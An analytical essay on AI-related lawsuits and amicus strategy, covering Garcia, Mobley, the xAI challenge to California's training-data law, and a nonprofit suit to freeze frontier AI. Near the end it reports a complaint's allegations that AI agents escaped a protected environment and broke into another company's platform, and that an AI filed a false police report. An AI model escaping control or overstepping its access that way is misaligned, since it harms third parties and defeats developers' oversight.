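Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett asked whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves its choices to software, such as an algorithm that shows users whatever it predicts they will like or an AI tool that decides which posts are "hateful" and removes them. She doubted that such choices always involve enough human judgment for the First Amendment to protect them.

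Critics thought the concurrence had little to do with chatbots. AEI called it "solo" and "speculative", and pointed out that Barrett was discussing how platforms handle other people's posts. The objection is fair, since no other justice joined the concurrence and a system that writes new sentences may be more or less expressive than one that sorts existing ones. But Conway had no closer precedent on AI and human intent, and she used the concurrence to explain a doubt, not to settle the matter.

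The youth groups had also stressed human intent, but this resemblance is poor evidence that they influenced Conway. Barrett's concurrence was less than a year old, and any lawyer writing about AI and free speech would have known it. Character Technologies had made speech central to its motion, so Garcia's lawyers had to address it whether or not any outside group filed a brief. Conway also faulted the defendants for not explaining why the output was speech. The request to wait for evidence fits her ruling best, but a plaintiff fighting an early dismissal nearly always makes that request.

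In June 2025 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, urged Conway to let the company appeal the ruling at once. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that first rulings on a new speech technology have large and lasting effects, and that her reliance on Barrett was "misplaced". A defendant has no automatic right to appeal at that point, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had considered whether chatbots produce speech, so the case left no binding precedent.

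### When hiring software acts for the employer

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. None hired him. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination, although he had not applied to work there. Federal job discrimination law covers employers, their agents and employment agencies. Workday said it only supplied software.

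Judge Rita Lin, who would later hear Anthropic's case in San Francisco, dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency. He amended it the next month to add the theories that Workday was the employers' agent and that it was an indirect employer because it controlled access to jobs. In April the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed an amicus brief supporting all three theories.

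Lin accepted the agent theory in July 2024. She reasoned that if employers let software reject applicants, the software's supplier does a job that employers traditionally did themselves. She found nothing in the statutes or earlier cases that distinguished "delegating functions to an automated agent versus a live human one". But she again rejected the employment agency theory, because Mobley had not shown that Workday found workers for employers.

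The EEOC supported two arguments. Lin accepted the agent theory, which Mobley had put in his complaint before the EEOC filed anything, and rejected the other. The EEOC's brief may have reassured her that the agency in charge of the law saw no difficulty in applying it to software, but she was clearly willing to disagree with the agency.

The ruling is relevant to AI risk because developers often answer complaints about their products by saying that customers decide how to use them. Lin's reasoning weakens this defence when customers hand a decision over to the software. The reasoning has limits, though, because the discrimination statutes mention agents explicitly and many other laws do not. Like Conway's order, this is also only an early ruling by a district court, and Mobley still had to prove his claims.

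### California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. The duty began in January 2026 and applies to free systems and small developers too (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

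xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction. It argued that California was forcing it to speak, that publishing the summaries would destroy the value of its trade secrets, and that the law was too vague to follow. Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary of the data, according to extracts from his order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He also complained of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, in a passage that Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes.

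Advocacy groups that exaggerate a bill's political purpose while campaigning for it may give its opponents a quotation to use in court. xAI argued that California wanted to influence what the company's models output, and quoted as evidence a phrase about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Judge Bernal was unpersuaded because the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a union group that had supported the bill, and not from a legislator or the law itself. Another judge might have taken it more seriously.

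### Three tests for a law that makes companies speak

The appeal depends largely on how strictly the judges examine the law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three tests the judges could use. Two are named after Supreme Court cases about advertising, *Central Hudson* (1980) and *Zauderer* (1985), and apply only to commercial speech.

| Test | What the state has to show | Who favours it for AB 2013 |
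|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | xAI |
| *Central Hudson* | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| *Zauderer* | The disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | California and most of its amici |

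The choice of standard can decide a case, because laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*. For example, AB 2013 requires developers to give the date when they first used each dataset. Under *Zauderer*, California could say that the date helps customers judge how current a model is, and that would probably be enough. Under *Central Hudson*, xAI could ask why customers need the date of first use if they already have the dates when the developer collected the data. Under strict scrutiny, California would have to show that disclosing the date serves a compelling purpose, which it almost certainly couldn't.

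Bernal first had to decide whether the summaries were commercial speech. The traditional definition is speech that proposes a commercial transaction, such as an advertisement, and a description of training data does not propose one. But the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, has also treated information about an actual or potential transaction as commercial speech. Bernal thought the summaries required by AB 2013 met this broader definition because people can use them to choose between models.

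Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he chose *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He wrote in his order that even xAI had proposed *Zauderer* as the right standard. California therefore won under a stricter test than it wanted, and Bernal warned that xAI still had a "distinct possibility" of winning once there was more evidence.

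This gave amici a good reason to file even though their side had won. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry about other statutes, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information. If the Ninth Circuit upholds AB 2013 under a strict test, xAI will lose the appeal, but other companies will find it easier to challenge those laws.

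### What the briefs added to California's case

In its own brief, filed on 15 July 2026, California described the summaries as factual product information and asked for a lenient test. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported that the state called transparency "an important governmental interest". Most of its supporters filed a week later, after the state had already made their main point to the court.

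Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit known as LASST, filed its brief with 18 organisations and ten individuals as co-signers. They include a privacy group, an association of voice actors, a campaign against sexual exploitation, Encode, several First Amendment scholars and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. This is the kind of unusual alliance that former clerks told Lynch would catch their attention.

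LASST called AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label" and asked the judges to adopt *Zauderer* explicitly. It noted that xAI's own lawyer had compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, while arguing that the data was a trade secret. xAI objected that the law was partly aimed at "biased" models, and LASST responded that bias in data is often a technical fault. For instance, a model trained only on weekday traffic will predict weekend traffic badly. LASST also said that financial advisers need to know what went into a model because of their legal duties to clients.

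The passages on child safety and mental health are less convincing. LASST wrote that parents care whether a chatbot's training data included child sexual abuse images, and that the public needs to know whether a model learned from data linked to suicidal thoughts. Both concerns are serious, but AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose either fact. OpenAI's summary, as Popular AI describes it, divides the training data for all its systems into a few broad sources, such as public material and data from partners. A parent could not tell from this whether the data contained anything illegal.

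Under *Zauderer*, a loose connection between the disclosure and the harm may be enough, but under *Central Hudson*, xAI could argue that such a loose connection means the law does not directly advance child safety. LASST's most alarming claims therefore help defend the law only if the judges first agree with LASST that *Zauderer* applies.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University defends free speech, so its support for a law that compels speech carries some weight. In its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argued that people need information about AI systems as citizens as well as consumers. That would give the state a broader reason to require disclosure, but it might also make the summaries look less like commercial speech. The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, joined another brief and stressed how few companies control the technology.

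A group of AI researchers and two organisations, one of which Russell leads, filed a brief together. They argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). For example, undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination, which occurs when the training data includes questions from the tests that developers use to advertise a model's abilities. This is probably the best use of technical expertise in the case, because a judge may well not know about contamination and it bears directly on whether customers can compare products.

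xAI has also tried to change the law as an amicus. Bernal had relied on *Stolfi*, a 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report information about their prices. Three weeks after he ruled, xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) urged the Supreme Court to take up the drug companies' challenge to that law. If the justices rejected *Stolfi*, California would lose its most helpful recent precedent without xAI having to win its own case. LASST anticipated this and told the Ninth Circuit that its argument also rested on two older decisions. Safety-focused organisations that follow only AI cases would have missed this one.

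### Where the appeal stands

Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the rest of the case in the meantime, but developers must still post their summaries.

At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The comparison with food labels does not answer her question well, because a food company knows exactly which facts belong on the label, while AB 2013 says a summary must include the 12 topics but is "not limited to" them. An amicus could have helped by proposing a limit, such as requiring only facts the developer already records and a customer could use to compare models.

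The judges may also avoid the dispute about tests by upholding Bernal's decision on the ground that xAI gave too little evidence to justify an early injunction, leaving the constitutional question for later. California's supporters would then get the outcome they wanted, but not the language they sought in the opinion.

### Ordinary product or catastrophic risk

Lawyers in all three cases asked judges to treat AI as something the law already covers. Garcia's lawyers called the chatbot a defective product. Mobley compared the software to a person who screens applicants for an employer, and LASST compared training data to ingredients. None of these arguments required a judge to believe that AI might kill large numbers of people.

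The argument in LASST's brief contains almost nothing about catastrophic risks. The phrase "catastrophic risks" appears only in the appendix, where a signatory describes his employer, the Future of Life Institute. Yet several signatories work mainly on such risks. A spokesman for one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that xAI's lawsuit was like an existential risk because it was unlikely to succeed but could do enormous damage if it did.

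Four months later, two other signatories, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, took the opposite approach and joined a lawsuit that asks a San Francisco court to stop five leading companies from developing or deploying new models. The complaint calls AI products "unsafe" and says that some "could kill us all", according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups haven't necessarily contradicted themselves, because they can successfully defend a modest disclosure law without mentioning the extreme danger needed to justify halting an industry.

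Talk of catastrophe could backfire in a disclosure case because *Zauderer* covers only uncontroversial facts, a limit the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit have taken more seriously since 2018. The table shows how the Ninth Circuit has treated several disclosure requirements. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the first four, and Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports the two climate rulings from November 2026.

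| What companies had to tell the public | Result |
|---|---|
| That carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines | Upheld |
| How they moderate hate speech, misinformation and other topics the state had listed | Blocked |
| How their online services might expose children to harm, and what they do about it | Blocked |
| That acrylamide and glyphosate might cause cancer | Blocked |
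| Greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy | Allowed |
| Indirect emissions and financial risks from climate change | Blocked for now |

The court has mostly allowed requirements to report fairly plain facts and blocked those that involve judgments about risk. The phone notice fits this pattern less well because it was a safety warning, though it referred to existing guidelines. The judges may also have had other reasons for dividing the climate rules as they did. Sokhansanj and Arnold see a similar distinction in the case law but say it is not a formal rule.

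If the pattern holds, a group that defended AB 2013 by warning of human extinction would help xAI. The company could reply that scientists disagree about extinction, so California was forcing it to take part in a controversy. Comparing training data to ingredients avoids that problem.

But it may do little for the laws that safety-focused organisations care about most. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and information about how they assess and reduce risks. That information looks less like an ingredient label and more like the reports on harm to children that the Ninth Circuit blocked. A ruling that AB 2013 is constitutional because it asks only for plain facts about a product could become the main precedent against SB 53.

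The product approach also has trouble with harm to strangers. Warning labels can help customers protect themselves, but they don't protect strangers, and a customer may be happy with a model that helps someone else attack a power grid. Product liability can cover injured bystanders, but normally only after the injury. Lawyers who want to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened need a statute, or a judge willing to issue an unusually broad order.

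An amicus could connect the two approaches by presenting severe risks as facts about a product wherever possible. When the Ninth Circuit blocked the content moderation law, it suggested that a state may make a company publish policies it already has. A developer's existing safety framework is one such policy. The results of tests the developer has already run are also facts, but its view of the chance of catastrophe is an opinion, which it could more plausibly refuse to publish. A brief that drew this distinction would protect more of SB 53 than a brief about ingredients, without asking judges to predict the future of AI.

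The rulings in these three cases do not prove that the ordinary-product approach persuades judges better than warnings of catastrophe. Garcia and Mobley sued over ordinary legal wrongs, and such a warning would have been out of place in either case. A fair comparison would need similar disputes in which lawyers took different approaches, and American courts have not yet decided enough of them. The better argument for the ordinary-product approach is that it gives judges a rule to apply, but in *Garcia* and *Mobley* the plaintiffs had already offered that rule before any amicus filed.

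## Whether safety organisations do better with briefs, coalitions or their own lawsuits

LASST has tried nearly every legal route open to a small safety organisation, so it is the best example for comparing those routes, although its record is short. It has filed a brief comparing training data to ingredients and another about virus research, and has organised letters to state attorneys general. Jason Harrow, who signed the ingredients brief, also represents the groups that asked a California court in November 2026 to freeze AI development. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is working on that lawsuit too.

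### How LASST thinks briefs help

Whitmer spent more than 15 years at Quinn Emanuel, a large litigation firm. The event page *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes LASST as the first nonprofit to use impact litigation for safe AI. Impact litigation is court work that aims to change the law for people outside the case.

LASST writes on its donation page that it follows court rulings on AI, including *Garcia* and *Mobley*, to find cases where a brief might influence an important decision and new precedents that might support a later lawsuit. It cares about the wording of opinions at least as much as about who wins. In its *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026), it told the Ninth Circuit that the court's "reasoning in this case, not merely its result" would shape how the Constitution applies to AI laws.

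LASST also helped write Encode's brief in *Musk v. OpenAI*. It credits the brief with turning OpenAI's restructuring into a public question about AI safety and with setting off a campaign against the restructuring. If that is right, the brief had most of its effect outside the courtroom, since the judge denied the injunction Encode wanted. But LASST makes the claim on a page that asks for donations, and a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI would have attracted attention anyway. An open letter might have had the same effect without giving OpenAI a reason to demand Encode's documents.

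### Asking for a narrower defeat

LASST's most original project concerns a lawsuit about Covid rather than AI. In *McKinniss v. EcoHealth Alliance*, people who had caught Covid or lost relatives to it sued a research nonprofit in New York, alleging that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan. One of their claims was strict liability, which makes anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with dynamite, pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were.

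The trial judge dismissed every claim. The judge could have relied only on the weaknesses of this particular case, but also wrote that "laboratory accidents are rare", that a laboratory is an appropriate place for research, and that the value of such research outweighs its risks. LASST wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it feared later courts would read this as a rule that strict liability never covers scientific research, no matter how dangerous. Most federal rules on making pathogens more dangerous apply only to federally funded research, so the threat of a lawsuit may be one of the few restraints on a private laboratory.

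LASST therefore filed a brief in the appeal, which three scientists and policy experts also signed. It wanted the appeals court to leave room for future judges to decide that some experiments are abnormally dangerous. It wrote that it did not want to change who won.

This is a good use of an amicus brief because neither party had a reason to make the request. The plaintiffs wanted to win, and the defendants were happy to win on the broadest possible ground. The appeal was also the right time to file, because only an appeals ruling would bind other judges.

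The brief's science is easier to criticise. It relies heavily on a report by a task force that all three experts had served on, so they were partly vouching for their own work. LASST calls the report as close to a consensus as anyone can find in a fierce debate, and it may be. But a judge who had declared accidents rare without hearing testimony would now have an opposing claim that was also untested. LASST could also have made the simpler legal point that a court should not rule on how often accidents happen without hearing evidence.

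The same problem could easily arise with AI. Suppose someone with poor evidence sues a developer over a cyberattack, and the judge dismisses the case while remarking that writing software can never be an abnormally dangerous activity. A safety organisation could ask the appeals court to uphold the dismissal for lack of evidence and leave the remark out. Success would be hard to prove, because the only sign of it would be the remark's absence from the appeals court's opinion.

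### Who files on the other side

Copyright cases show most clearly which organisations regularly file briefs supporting AI companies. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued over song lyrics in Claude's training data and answers. *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks these suits, records that both sides asked Judge Eumi Lee for summary judgment in spring 2026. Outside groups and academics filed at least six briefs.

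Two of the six briefs supported the publishers. RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) came from the record companies' trade association and seven other music groups, and Association of American Publishers (2026) came from four groups of publishers and writers. The other four supported Anthropic. Three technology trade groups, CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice, filed the *Brief of the Computer and Communications Industry Association* (2026). The law firm Constantine Cannon (2026) filed for Chamber of Progress and Engine, which promote the technology industry's interests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote its own *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), and a group of academics filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors* (2026).

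Anthropic therefore had twice as many briefs as the publishers but half as many organisations, six against twelve. Which side had more support depends on which of these is counted, and Collins's research on the Supreme Court suggests that the number of briefs matters slightly more than the number of signatures.

Several of these groups appeared again in August 2026 in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a suit before Judge Charles Breyer by authors over the use of their books to train language models. CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice again filed together for the defendants. EFF and Chamber of Progress also supported the defendants again, this time jointly, in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). Three of the four publishing and writers' groups, AAP, N/MA and STM, returned with a *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026).

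| Repeat filer | Side | *Concord*, spring 2026 | *Mosaic*, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice | AI company | Joint brief | Joint brief |
| Chamber of Progress | AI company | With Engine | With EFF |
| EFF | AI company | Alone | With Chamber of Progress |
| Publishers' groups (AAP, N/MA and STM) | Copyright owners | With the Authors Guild | Joint brief |

In copyright cases, the AI companies face other industries, such as record companies, that can afford lawyers and file briefs just as regularly. A family suing over a chatbot has no such industry behind it. The consumer lawyers' associations that file briefs in product liability appeals can help, but they care more about compensation than about how developers test their models. Safety organisations could fill part of that gap.

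Safety organisations are unlikely to face only trade associations. EFF also supported Anthropic in 2025, in the authors' class action *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Civil-liberties groups may well side with a company again when a safety rule affects what people can say or read, and a judge will find them harder to dismiss than a trade association.

Both copyright cases were still in trial courts when outside groups filed their briefs. Judge Breyer had set a procedure for such briefs in June, as Judge Lin had done in Anthropic's case. Federal judges in Northern California, where many AI companies are based, seem to expect outside groups to file briefs in major AI cases.

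### What a brief costs

Filers seldom publish what a brief cost them. Larsen and Devins mention a $531,000 bill, but it was for organising amici in a large dispute. As a rough estimate, if a 25-page brief takes 100 hours, including the time spent getting co-signers to agree on the text, a law firm that charges $800 an hour would bill $80,000. A nonprofit's staff lawyer who costs $200,000 a year and works 1,800 hours would cost about $11,000 for the same work.

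If a brief raised the chance of winning by two percentage points, as Collins estimated for the Supreme Court in an earlier period, a nonprofit would spend about $550,000 on staff time for every result it changed. At the law firm's price, it would spend $4 million. Both figures would be higher if the true effect were smaller. Spending that much makes sense for a ruling that decides how a whole industry tests its products, but not for a routine motion.

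Free help from law firms lowers the cost of a brief. Quinn Emanuel, Whitmer's old firm, charged LASST nothing for the *McKinniss* brief. AI safety groups may find such help harder to get, because many large firms represent AI companies or would like to, and a partner may not want to annoy a client over an unpaid brief. LASST used one of its own lawyers and Harrow's small firm for its brief in *xAI v. Bonta*.

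A brief also takes time, and the same 100 hours could go into finding facts. LASST examined xAI's corporate filings and discovered that the company was no longer a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider the public as well as shareholders. According to LASST, xAI had told at least one court and the public that it still was one. Lawyers could prove the change in status from official records, which they can't do with an opinion about AI safety.

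### One broad brief or several

LASST gathered 28 co-signers for a single brief in *xAI v. Bonta*, a mixture unusual enough to win a clerk's attention.

LASST wrote in its press release that xAI believes consumers have no real interest in information about training data, and that the "size and breadth" of the coalition suggests otherwise. Posner would have called this a vote, and nineteen organisations and ten individuals are a poor sample of California's consumers. A judge who wants to know whether people use the training data summaries would learn more from evidence that somebody had used them. The coalition's size may still be a good reason for a journalist to cover the brief.

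A broad coalition also affects which arguments a brief can include. Child-safety groups, voice actors and financial specialists all have reasons to want disclosure, and LASST's brief touches on each of their concerns. Its weakest passages are those furthest from what the law requires companies to disclose. A brief that all 29 signatories can accept will probably contain few claims that any of them would find risky, and it may leave out the most useful argument because only a few of them understand it.

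Other supporters of California's law filed separately. The Knight Institute argued in its own brief that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products and services (*Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*). The Open Markets Institute joined another coalition's brief, and AI researchers filed on the technical questions. Industry uses the same approach. When Anthropic asked for permission to appeal in *Bartz*, technology groups warned of "ruinous financial liability" for a whole industry, while the Library Copyright Alliance filed a separate brief with the advocacy groups Authors Alliance, EFF and Public Knowledge (*Bartz v. Anthropic Amicus Brief*, 2025). PYMNTS reported that the two sets of groups raised different issues.

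Several briefs are better when there are several arguments, each made by a filer who knows the subject. For one argument, a single brief saves the judges time and the filers money. A group with one good technical point should probably write its own short brief and leave the other arguments to a broader coalition. Stuart Russell is among LASST's signatories, but his expertise is more useful in the researchers' brief, where the judges can connect it to a claim about how models work.

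Choosing political allies takes similar care. Florida's Republican attorney general has asked a court to restrict new AI models, and so has Matthew Platkin, a Democrat and former attorney general of New Jersey, who is the lead lawyer in the November lawsuit. A brief with support from both parties could therefore be realistic, and it would help a safety organisation avoid a partisan label. But the allies would have to agree on the rule they want, and people who dislike AI companies for different reasons may agree only that the company should lose.

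### Experts who work for the industry

Few advocacy groups can match the credibility of the AI workers who supported a competitor, Anthropic, against the Department of War. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, filed a brief on the day Anthropic sued (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic*).

Employees will find this harder to repeat in a lawsuit against their own companies. Someone at OpenAI who thinks its safeguards are inadequate could lose their job for saying so, and probably has a duty not to disclose the confidential information they have. Academics such as Russell are freer to speak but know less about the systems a company has not released. Former employees are freer to speak than current ones and know more than academics, but the most interesting things they know may have to be introduced as evidence,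 as in Musk's case.

### Supporting neither side

In June 2026 five human rights and technology groups, including Access Now and the Center for Constitutional Rights, filed a brief supporting neither party in Anthropic's San Francisco case. Tech Justice Law's *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026) explains their view that both the Trump administration and the technology companies must protect civilians.

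Supporting neither side was honest, since a group that objects to military AI has little reason to want either the Pentagon or its supplier to win. But nobody had asked Judge Lin to decide what either owed civilians, and both briefs she quoted in August supported Anthropic.

A neutral brief has a better chance when it concerns the wording of a ruling the judge must give anyway. LASST's request in *McKinniss* is one example. Another would be a request, in a dispute between two AI companies, that the judge not define "safety testing" more broadly than the contract requires. A neutral filer must state clearly what it wants the judge to do, because no party will explain this on its behalf.

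### When the organisation brings the case

An amicus has to work with the claims and evidence that the parties chose. Safety organisations have three main ways to get more control.

| Route | Who decides what to ask for | Can it put facts in front of the decision-maker? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amicus brief | The parties | General facts, but not evidence | The judge can ignore it |
| Lawsuit for an injured client | The client | Yes, with witnesses and company documents | The client may want to settle |
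| Lawsuit in the organisation's own name | The organisation | Yes, with witnesses and company documents | Showing that it suffered an injury itself |
| Letter to an attorney general | The attorney general | Yes, without formal rules | The attorney general can ignore it |

Lawsuits on behalf of injured clients have so far produced the clearest rulings on AI harm. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* sets out the group's premise that conduct illegal for a person should not become lawful because software carried it out. The group relied on long-established product liability and consumer protection law in Megan Garcia's lawsuit. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticises the design of consumer technology, has helped launch cases against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google. It hopes the cases will lead courts to answer questions about product liability and the First Amendment,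 according to its *Policy in Action*.

A client like Garcia has clearly suffered an injury, so she has standing, the legal right to sue. Her lawyers can demand a company's internal messages and question its engineers under oath. However, they must put her interests ahead of the cause. If a company offers a grieving parent a fair settlement, her lawyers cannot refuse it just to seek a precedent from an appeals court. Garcia's own case ended in a settlement. Lawsuits of this kind also depend on an injury that has already happened, so they cannot prevent a first catastrophe.

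### Letters to attorneys general

State attorneys general oversee charities, and ordinary citizens usually cannot sue to make a charity keep to its purpose. Opponents of OpenAI's restructuring therefore had good reason to write to the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. In open letters, the coalition Not For Private Gain asked both officials to protect OpenAI's charitable mission. LASST helped to organise the coalition, and Whitmer co-wrote the letters.

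In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control over the company. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. LASST claims that its work helped convince OpenAI. The Berkman Klein Center writes that the letters "helped secure major concessions", but this appears in a speaker's biography, which speakers normally supply themselves.

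The claim is plausible, because the letters went to the two attorneys general who could block the plan, and OpenAI named its talks with them as a reason for changing it. But both offices were already looking into the restructuring, and Musk was suing over it, so the attorneys general might have insisted on the same terms without the coalition. The letters probably made it harder for either of them to approve the plan quietly.

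Letters to an attorney general have practical advantages over briefs. They have no page limit and need no permission from a judge. The attorney general can also consider former employees' first-hand accounts and use legal powers to check them.

Coalitions don't set legal precedent. When an attorney general negotiates a settlement, no judge explains why the company had to agree, so the next charity that wants to become a company can argue that its situation is different. The next attorney general may also be less interested. LASST is still pressing for stronger terms, and its discovery about xAI shows that a company can later drop a structure it once advertised as a safeguard.

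### The lawsuit to freeze AI development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs are the long-standing consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Whitmer is one of the lawyers listed on their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, though LASST is not a plaintiff.

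The nonprofits are asking for an unusually broad order. It would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on the day of the complaint, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). It would also bar them from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private groups ask a judge to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a post on a site that follows AI incidents, lists five practices they object to. Two are pursuing AI that improves itself and pursuing general or superhuman intelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's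 computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger the health or comfort of a whole community.

The complaint starts by describing how hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and broke into another company's platform, and how OpenAI found out only days later. It also describes an AI system that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

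An amicus could have quoted the same statements, but as plaintiffs the groups can offer them as evidence against the companies that made them. If the case survives long enough, the groups can also ask what the companies' own tests showed before each release, which they could not do through a brief.

### Whether the plaintiffs can stay in court

The companies will probably first argue that the nonprofits have no right to sue. California requires private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property. According to ABC News, the groups claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models.

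That argument has a real chance in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can sue if it spent staff time responding to a business practice that threatened its existing mission, as long as it did not spend that time preparing the lawsuit. Federal courts are stricter. In a 2024 case about abortion pills, the US Supreme Court ruled that an organisation cannot give itself standing by spending money to oppose something. This probably helps explain why the groups chose a state court.

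The companies can reply that a group like the Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn people about AI, so it diverted no resources by doing so. That argument is weaker against a plaintiff that had other work to neglect, and EconoTimes reports that the complaint describes Irreplaceable as such a plaintiff.

Public nuisance claims are harder to make. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, so manufacturers can be held liable, but in that case the hazard already existed. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a nuisance case against an opioid maker in 2021, partly because it thought judges should not take over the regulation of an industry. A judge could easily apply the same reasoning to AI. California courts may also decline to issue orders under the Unfair Competition Law that would require them to settle complex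 economic policy.

The order would also be hard to enforce. A new model may write better code than its predecessor and give worse medical advice, and the judge would have to decide whether it is "more capable". Companies outside the lawsuit, including those in China, could carry on as before. A narrower order against releasing agents that break into other people's computers would be easier to justify, because hacking is already illegal and the complaint includes examples of it.

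Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, makes a similar distinction. He finds the evidence that AI systems have got around safety controls credible, but calls the complaint's claims about existential threats speculative. The companies' lawyers will surely call those claims speculative too, and will add that an executive's guess about the future proves nothing about any particular model.

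Even if the quotations persuade the judge, lawyers who see a company's warnings used against it will advise executives to stop giving them. That would hurt safety advocates, because the leaders' frankness is one of the main reasons the public takes these risks seriously.

### What the lawsuit has achieved so far

According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had responded by 13 November, and *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reported no ruling four days later. A suit of this size could take years and thousands of hours of lawyers' time. Beside its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), Public Citizen argues that litigation in general can "meaningfully slow abuses of power". A plaintiff who believes this may think a lawsuit worthwhile even if it eventually fails.

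State governments may get results sooner. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. After that filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The judge had not ruled, and the company may have paused for other reasons. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, asking for a court order that forbids it to develop self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

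Attorneys general can usually enforce consumer law without showing that they lost money themselves, so they avoid the nonprofits' first problem. They also have investigators and a public mandate. A safety organisation could support them with a brief on what "aligned" should mean and how to test for it. The judges will need to answer both questions if they grant the order.

Opponents of a slowdown can also go to court. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September case accusing four companies of conspiring to slow AI development. A court order has one advantage over a voluntary pause here, because companies that obey a judge are not making an agreement with their competitors.

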